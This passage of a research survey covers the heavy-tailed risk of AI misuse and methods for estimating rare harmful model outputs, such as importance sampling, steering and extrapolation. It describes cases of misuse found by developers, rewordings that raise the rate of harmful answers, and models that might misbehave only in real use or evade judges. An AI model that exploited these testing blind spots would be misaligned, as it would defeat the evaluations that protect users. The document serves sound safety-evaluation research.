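Clauset and colleagues studied 9,101 terrorist attacks since 1968 that each killed at least one person. The average attack killed 4.35 people, while the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths in the data. The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths fit a Pareto tail well, with an index of 1.38 (standard error 0.06). At that index the mean is finite, and the worst 1% of attacks in the tail account for about 28% of its deaths. Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal distribution, a common alternative with a thinner tail. They conclude that the largest attacks are not statistical outliers, since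 the same curve describes them and the smaller ones. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) extends the data to 13,274 fatal attacks up to 2008 and describes the pattern as largely stable over 40 years.

Wars have a heavier tail. Clauset and colleagues cite earlier work that implies an index of about 1, on the border between a finite and an infinite mean. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 2,000 years of wars and found that the true mean death toll is considerably larger than the average of the recorded tolls. Cirillo adds in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, that the index for wars is often below 1. He notes that this makes the mean appear infinite, but it is finite because the world's population limits the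 toll.

The evidence on epidemics is more disputed. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Because a toll cannot exceed the world's population, they transformed the numbers with a formula that moves this limit to infinity and barely changes ordinary tolls. They then fitted a Pareto-type tail, with an index of about 0.62, and converted the result back into a finite "shadow mean", which raised their estimate of the average toll to 7 million.

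That index was estimated from about 25 epidemics, the ones with more than roughly 200,000 deaths. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes distributions with finite means. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal, which always has a finite mean, could fit them equally well. The fitted Pareto index also kept rising as he raised the threshold for counting an epidemic as large, as it did in simulated log-normal data.

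Whether or not Corral's objection is right, the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to the expected death toll of the next one. The log-normal distribution he fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the average of the data, and more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than were alive in 2020.

Several datasets on cyber incidents also have very heavy tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach and found an index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for organisations of every type and size they examined. A review, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), lists later estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss was about 160 times the median and larger than 90% of individual losses.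 About 1.4% of the incidents cost more than $100 million, and 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found less extreme indices, between 1.17 and 1.24, in complaints about cybercrime, 87% of which were about fraud. The mean is finite in that range, but the top 1% of losses in the tail would still make up more than 40% of the tail's total.

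### How far these figures apply to AI

Most dangerous answers lead to nothing, but this alone doesn't remove a heavy tail. Let p be the chance that a dangerous answer leads to an attack. The chance that the answer causes harm above x is then

p × P(harm of an attack > x)

If the probability p that a dangerous answer contributes to an attack is small, large harms are rarer, but the tail index is unchanged. If attacks planned with AI resemble other attacks, the harm from dangerous answers has the same tail index as the harm from attacks, even if p is one in a million.

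Some harms have heavy tails because one victim leads to others. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), the death toll of a pandemic has an undefined mean even though its growth rate has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak keeps doubling and has an even chance of stopping at each stage. Long runs of doublings are rare, but an outbreak twice as large is only half as likely, which gives a tail index of 1. Cirillo and Taleb therefore warn against comparing epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, where one victim doesn't lead to another. The same distinction is useful for AI. A pathogen spreads from person to person, and one intrusion into a software supplier can expose all its customers. Bad medical advice in a private conversation mostly harms the person who asked for it.

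It is still an assumption that AI-assisted attacks will resemble past ones. Nearly all recorded epidemics were natural, and many occurred before modern medicine. The index for terrorism varies with the type of weapon, so a technology that changed which weapons people could use might change the index. AI could make the tail lighter by helping many unskilled people carry out small attacks, or heavier by helping a few capable groups carry out very large ones. The historical data support expecting a heavy tail in these domains, but they are too imprecise to supply an index for calculations about AI.

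### Misuse among accounts

Direct evidence on AI misuse comes mostly from developers' threat reports, which describe cases the developers chose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these few dozen cases as the most notable and novel activity it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., 2025) gives a total of just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

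These numbers are tiny compared with the total number of banned accounts. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year and reversing 42,000 of those bans on appeal. But Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or connecting from unsupported countries, and it does not break down the total by reason or severity, so we cannot conclude that a few dozen of those accounts did nearly all the harm.

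Accounts are also a poor unit for measuring concentration, because one actor can hold many. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. It accounted for about 80% of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to five Chinese companies, though that share is approximate because the counting periods differed. Misuse is therefore probably more concentrated among actors than among accounts.

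The reach of the reported operations varied by orders of magnitude. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the account did not stop the platform, which runs on local models. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little engagement.

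Reach is only loosely related to harm, though. A person whose phone a government can monitor may never suffer for it, or may go to prison because of it. OpenAI has similar trouble measuring the effects of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a romance scam that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Some propaganda posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views, and others got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, so the model's output was a poor predictor of the effect.

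*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to showing how severity is distributed. It scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and that had enough detail to analyse. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds ratings of the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The mean was 46.8, and one espionage group scored 100. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network) averaged 56.4.

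A scale that stops at 100 can't reveal a heavy tail, so the worst actor's score of only about twice the average isn't evidence against one. The espionage group would have scored 100 whether it did ten times as much damage as a typical actor or a million times as much. Guru and colleagues designed the score to show defenders which cases deserve attention, not to estimate losses.

Their results show that the most dangerous users are hard to identify by the number of attack techniques they use, which was only weakly correlated with an account's risk score (r = 0.27). The espionage group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of that increase.

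Cheaper attacks may also lead to more small incidents. Anthropic expects AI agents to cut the cost of each cyber operation while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, which would make less valuable targets worth attacking. Total harm would then rise even if the worst attacks did not become more severe.

The gravest outcomes in these reports are mostly hypothetical. In Yemen, a group that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research with possible military uses, including work on bird flu, but it does not assert that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Like a test that finds no failures, this record doesn't rule out rare catastrophes. If AI misuse caused a mass-casualty event once every 50 years on average, there would still be a 94%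 chance of seeing none in three years.

### Rare harms that add up across many users

The pattern is different among people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of three problems in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
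| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of messages also includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that month, and got about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.05% of those would be 1.25 million.

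OpenAI warns that these estimates could change significantly. When a condition is this rare, a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of healthy users can flag more healthy people than ill ones. The three groups also overlap. Most importantly, the figures count people who may be in distress. ChatGPT did not make most of them ill, and it may have helped some. The harm depends on how often its answers made matters worse, which the figures don't measure. If its answers did so for 1% of the users with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

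Harm from AI use can be as grave as a death, but it isn't heavy-tailed like the harm from epidemics. Each conversation mainly affects one person, so no single conversation can account for much of the total. Dangerous queries are a tiny fraction of traffic, but their harm is spread across a very large number of people. Rarity and a heavy tail are therefore separate properties, and a safeguard may have to deal with only one of them.

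A developer can track a harm that occurs thousands of times a week. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesirable responses in these three areas by 65% to 80%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders scored 91% of the new model's responses as acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for an acceptable response is somewhat uncertain. Still, an average over the relevant conversations is informative here, unlike the average of the 72 epidemics.

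But all these users share one model, so its failures can be correlated across them. An update that made the model more willing to encourage delusions could affect hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people in the same week. Harm per update might therefore have a heavy tail, even though harm per conversation would still have a thin one.

### Which harms fit which pattern

Biological misuse is the strongest candidate for a heavy tail, because pathogens spread by themselves and past epidemics have varied enormously in size. This evidence comes almost entirely from history, not from AI use. Cyber intrusions are the next strongest candidate, supported by loss data from several sources and by recent AI-assisted cases in which one breach exposed many organisations. Surveillance tools may also be a candidate, since a single subscriber's project could reach most of a country, but nobody has measured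 the resulting harm.

Harm to distressed users, wrong advice and wasted time all seem to be spread across many cases. Fraud falls between spread-out and concentrated harm. Most of its many victims lose modest sums, but the complaint data suggest that a small share of cases accounts for much of the money lost.

No one can say which group does more harm in total. Suppose that bad answers to people in crisis contribute to 100 deaths a year, and that AI also adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Careful researchers could detect the first within a few years, but there is a more than 99% chance that the second would cause no deaths for them to count over 80 years.

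Better data would narrow the uncertainty, at least for the more frequent harms. The most useful data would be a random sample of confirmed misuse cases, grouped by actor, with the resulting financial losses, injuries or deaths. A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could help sort these cases, but ranks alone can't show how much worse one case is than another. Developers would also need to learn what happened after the conversation. Anthropic says it can no longer see influence operations once they go live, and OpenAI often has only the criminals' own claims about their victims. For distressed users, the missing figure is how many were worse off after talking to a chat model than they would have been without it.

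## Estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one query

Collecting data on the severity of real harm may take years. The elicitation probability of a dangerous query is easier to study, because a developer can run the query as many times as it likes before release. But if the probability is one in a million, even a rough estimate requires millions of answers. Researchers have recently found several ways to reduce the number of answers needed, mostly by studying a version of the model, or a subset of its possible answers, in which harmful answers are common.

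### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, none of which contained jailbreaks, from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. They put each request to five small open models, first once and then 10,000 times. They had a language model score every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: most probable answer only | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
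|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers it failed on more. A developer who used an ordinary benchmark to choose between them could therefore pick the one that is worse at resisting a persistent attacker.

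These percentages show only whether a harmful answer ever appeared. An estimate of the elicitation probability, P, is needed to distinguish a request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries from one that does so half the time. If a tester counts the harmful answers among n samples, the typical error is about 1/√(nP) of the true value. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100/P answers, which is a million if P is 1 in 10,000 and 100 million if P is one in a million. If P were one in a million for all 313 requests, testing them would take about 31 billion answers.

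### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws answers from a second, less safe model, called the proposal model, and corrects for the difference between the two. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to the query, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers:

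P = Σ p(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] h(x) over answers from the proposal model. The tester can therefore draw k answers from that model and calculate

P̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Each term has an expected value of P, so their average does too. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, however small k is. The proposal model only needs to have some chance of giving every harmful answer the original model could give. The weights are easy to calculate because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

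Suppose the original model refuses a query 99.99% of the time and gives one particular harmful answer 0.01% of the time, while the proposal model does each half the time. The harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of every 100 answers from the proposal model will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the true rate. The typical error with 100 answers is 10% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about a million answers for the same precision, and with only 100 the estimate would be zero 99% of the time.

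Now suppose there are two harmful answers, A and B, and the proposal model rarely gives the second.

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00005 | 0.499 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In about 90% of runs with 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In most of the other runs, B appears once, which adds 0.05/100 = 0.0005 and raises the estimate to more than five times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but a typical run is too low, and nothing in its results shows that an answer is missing.

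The variance formula explains why:

Var(P̂) = (1/k) × [Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − P²]

The sum is large if some harmful answer is much more likely under the original model than under the proposal model. The best proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does, so q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P. Every weight would then equal P and the variance would be zero. Nobody can build this model directly, because that would require already knowing P, but it is a useful target.

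### Choosing a proposal model

Angell and colleagues approximate that target with *activation steering*, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. A stronger shift makes harmful answers more common but less like the ones the original model would give, so the weights become more uneven.

Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the original. *Mixing* averages the two models' probabilities for each token, so the proposal can give any answer the original can. With *switching*, the steered model writes the first part of the answer and the original model writes the rest. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the original, so they don't affect the weight. This matters for long answers. If p were 1% lower than q at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

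Angell and colleagues chose the three settings with the *cross-entropy method*. It starts with a batch of answers from randomly chosen proposals and weights each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. It then selects the settings that make these weighted answers most probable. One batch is enough to compare every combination of settings, because the comparison requires only the probabilities of answers already collected. They did this on 10% of the requests and used the selected proposal for all of them. For each of the five models, this proposal had a lower squared error than the alternatives they tried.

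### How much it saves, and what it reveals

With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions that sometimes drew flattery or invented facts. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer, as expected from the theory, because direct sampling needs more answers as P falls.

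The saving is much smaller than in the example with one harmful answer, probably because real harmful answers are so varied. The comparison also can't validate the smallest estimates. Even when 10 of 10,000 direct samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for P runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues report one estimate of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling. That estimate could be far too low if the proposal model missed some kinds of harmful answer.

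They found that rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability, even without any attempt at a jailbreak. They used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million. One rewording, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, had a probability of 28%.

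The highest of 25 noisy estimates will be partly luck, so new answers were drawn to check the result. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings, so the effect is clearly real. A very low estimate for one phrasing is therefore poor evidence that a topic is safe, since ordinary users will phrase the same request in many ways.

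Estimates for many phrasings are more useful. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed τ, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new queries will. Using a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because rewordings of the same request probably fell on both sides of the split. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst test query, whereas the forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries.

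### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling works only if the proposal distribution can produce the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with an approach that needs no examples of the failure. They built inputs by drawing each token independently, for instance from tokens common in Python code, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. They ran the models at temperature 0, so only the inputs were random.

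The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

The two importance sampling methods sample more often from inputs that raise the model's score for the target token. One treats each position separately, while the other changes one token at a time and can account for interactions between positions. *Activation extrapolation* instead records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

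The better of the two extrapolation methods split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumed that the parts were independent. It could then combine any first part with any second part, so n recordings gave n² artificial ones. With 65,536 runs, this gave about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. Both importance sampling methods were still more accurate. Both extrapolation methods did better than direct sampling, although the simpler one barely did.

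The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, nevertheless preferred activation extrapolation, partly because it may be impossible to find an input that produces the rare output. For example, a model might calculate SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate that string's probability. Testers might similarly never find an input that triggers bad behaviour in a model that misbehaves only when it recognises real use.

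The other reason is that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, they would find inputs that cause failures and train on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could give them a new way to reduce failures that no search had found. The argument is good, but the evidence so far comes from single tokens, which a developer could filter out, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge.

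Their comparison also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tended to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

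The newer method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if an activation has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each of six successive levels, given that it reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the newer method did better than the older extrapolation method on two of the three models and about the same on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who must keep the rate of seriously harmful answers below a hard threshold may reasonably prefer overestimates.

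### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe model, but they create a series of models between it and the original. (A rollout is one sampled answer.) Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, works with logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token:

logits(α) = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

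Setting α to 1 gives the original model, and 0 gives the less safe one. The method starts near the original and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each step, until the model complies in at least half of them. It then raises α back towards 1, sampling more answers per step, and stops when the model complies in none of them.

Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so they fit a line and extend it to α = 1, the original model. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7. It falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the estimate at α = 1 is about 0.03%. If the line were actually 1.5 times as steep beyond α = 0.7, the true rate would be less than a fifth of that estimate.

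Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a random request from the first group than to a random one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling.

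However, AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a method could overestimate every probability tenfold and still get a perfect score. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew answers directly from the less safe model, without choosing the proposal carefully as Angell and colleagues did. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can find risky requests with little compute, but weaker evidence that it gives accurate probabilities or beats well-tuned importance sampling.

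Pernice and Aranguri state two limitations. The method requires a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Developers usually have less safe versions of their models, so the second limitation is probably more serious. With 100 answers per step, the lowest rate the method can normally observe is about 1%. To estimate a rate of one in a million, it must extend the line over another four orders of magnitude. If the line bends over that range, collecting more answers at the same settings won't correct the error.

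### Searching among the original model's own answers

Other methods do without a less safe model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique from physics called transition path sampling. It is a form of *Markov chain sampling*, in which each sample is a random modification of the one before. The method cuts an existing text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If s is the old text's score for the property of interest and s′ is the new text's score, the method keeps the new text with probability

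min(1, e^(b(s′ − s)))

A higher-scoring text always replaces the old one, while a lower-scoring text sometimes does. With b = 2, a text that scores one point lower has a 14% chance of replacing it. A larger b pushes the chain further into the tail. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with several values of b and reweighted the results to recover the probabilities under ordinary sampling.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, would write text that is very hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million directly sampled stories, its method reached much rarer texts than direct sampling did and gave narrower confidence intervals in the tail. According to the conference's plain-language summary of the paper, 8 million generations were enough to study texts expected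 only once in 100 trillion samples. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, and the paper concludes that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

The method also produces examples of the rare behaviour. Some of the least readable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model assigned them a high probability. Few testers would have thought to look for that. However, the method needs a score that rises gradually. If a judge gives almost every answer a zero, the chain has nothing to guide it, and researchers have to find a smoother measure that tracks the harm.

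*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also samples only from the original model. Its method pauses the model partway through writing many answers in parallel, groups the partial answers by how suspicious they look, and copies some and discards others so that each group has about the same number. Suppose 95 of 100 partial answers look harmless and five look suspicious, and each has a weight of 0.01. After the copying and discarding, each group has 50 answers, and each answer has a weight of 0.019 in the harmless group and 0.001 in the suspicious group. Each group's total weight is unchanged, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

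In one test, the true rate of toxic continuations of a children's story was about 1 in 80,000. The best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and their average estimate over 40 runs was closer to the true rate than that of Angell and colleagues' method. But the results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until more than six times as many continuations counted as toxic, and reused the samples they already had. Estimates from the methods with a specially built proposal were then off by about 60%, while those from the best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%. Developers often revise their definitions of harm, so reusing samples this way could save them a lot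 of repeated testing.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods depend on something to decide which answers are harmful. Let f be the share of harmless answers that a judge wrongly flags and t the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags. As *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains, the rate that the judge reports is

f + (t − f) × P

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The reported rate is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001, about 1,000 times the true rate, because in a million answers the judge flags about 1,000 harmless ones and one harmful one. The reported rate would be nearly the same, 0.001000, for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

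A tester who knows f and t can solve the formula for P. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes this kind of correction by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels. The correction can work well for common failures, but not for a rate of one in a million, because the tester would have to know f to within about one in a million. That would take around a billion human-labelled harmless answers.

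People would have far less to read if they reviewed only the flagged answers, about 1,000 per million in this example. Reviewers who misjudged 5% of the harmless ones would still leave about 50 false positives alongside the one real failure, so several people would need to check each flagged answer.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it estimates the rate at which the judge flags answers as harmful. In the earlier example with 100 samples, about 50 were refusals, each with a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals, it has about a 5% chance of flagging at least one of them. One such error adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true value. Testers should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

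Real judges can be much worse than this on unusual answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people relabelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models, and rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. (The paper gives 78% as the share rated harmful, but its description of the ratings fits the counts given here.) Heavy sampling can therefore collect many false positives, though this dataset contains only flagged answers and so doesn't show how often the judge flags an ordinary refusal.

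Judge errors make the results from 10,000 answers per request less certain. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, which appeared to fail on only 17.9% of requests. But the judge's error rate may differ between models, so only human checks could establish how many of the other models' failures were real.

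*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten flagged answers would give a 92% chance that at least one was. The true chance is probably lower, because a judge may make the same mistake repeatedly on one request.

### From small models to deployed ones

The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers usually don't. The method of Dorman and colleagues requires only the model's text and an interface that lets the model continue a partial answer. The method of Liu and colleagues can also group partial answers by the judge's score alone, though this is usually less accurate than grouping them by the model's internal activations.

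Nearly all these tests involve one query and one answer, whereas real conversations have many turns. Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the weights across turns and using another model to simulate the user. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated user was, and the weights would probably become more uneven as the conversation got longer. Models that reason at length before answering raise the same problem. Pernice and Aranguri suggest running an entire multi-turn attack against each of their intermediate models and extrapolating the attack's success rate. This method doesn't need the weights, but it still relies on straight-line extrapolation.

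The models in these studies are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Computing power may not be the main obstacle to testing larger models, since Dorman and colleagues used about a billion tokens for their analysis, roughly a millionth of what Google reported processing in a month. It is less clear whether a steered version of a leading model would fail in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise, in which case even a perfect sampling method would underestimate how often the model gives them.

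## Forecasting the worst queries of a whole deployment

A developer could measure the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 test queries perfectly and still know little about the worst of the next billion. The formula of Angell and colleagues does not extend beyond the worst query tested, so a forecaster must make an assumption about untested queries to go further.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

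Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test set, using a method they published in February 2025. A test with one answer per query can hardly distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from a 1 in a trillion chance. The method uses this difference by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query, even if none has failed, and converting it to an *elicitation score*:

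ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −1.53 at 1% and 0.37 at 50%. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so a line fitted to scores never predicts a probability above 1.

Jones and colleagues then rank the scores. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score is a level that roughly one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth-highest is a level that roughly one in 100 exceeds. They plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores, fit a straight line to the points for the ten highest scores, and extend it to rarer queries.

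Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size, gives some reason to expect a line. Suppose we draw N queries and record the highest score, M. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates, if the distribution of M settles into a fixed shape as N grows (after suitable shifting and rescaling), that shape must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which

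P(M ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. Now let S(x) be the share of all queries with a score above x. The highest of N scores is at most x only if all N are, so when S(x) is small,

P(M ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))^N ≈ exp(−N × S(x))

Setting the two expressions equal gives N × S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives

log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log N

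This is a straight line in x, which we can write as log S(x) = ax + b with a negative slope a. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

We convert the forecast back into a probability by calculating exp(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is apparently a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here.

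The theorem doesn't show that real elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. As intuition for that choice, Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries in search of the worst one to training a model for longer. Both are kinds of optimisation, and a model's prediction error falls predictably with more training. Even in the Gumbel family, the straight line may fit only over a limited range. If scores followed a bell curve, for instance, log S(x) would keep bending downwards, and a straight line would overestimate the risk of very rare queries.

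### What the line predicts

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Elicitation score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.41 |
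| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −1.00 |

Every tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The raw probabilities rose a hundredfold from the first row to the second, and extending that trend instead would give 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million. The misprinted formula would give 99.6% at 100,000 queries.

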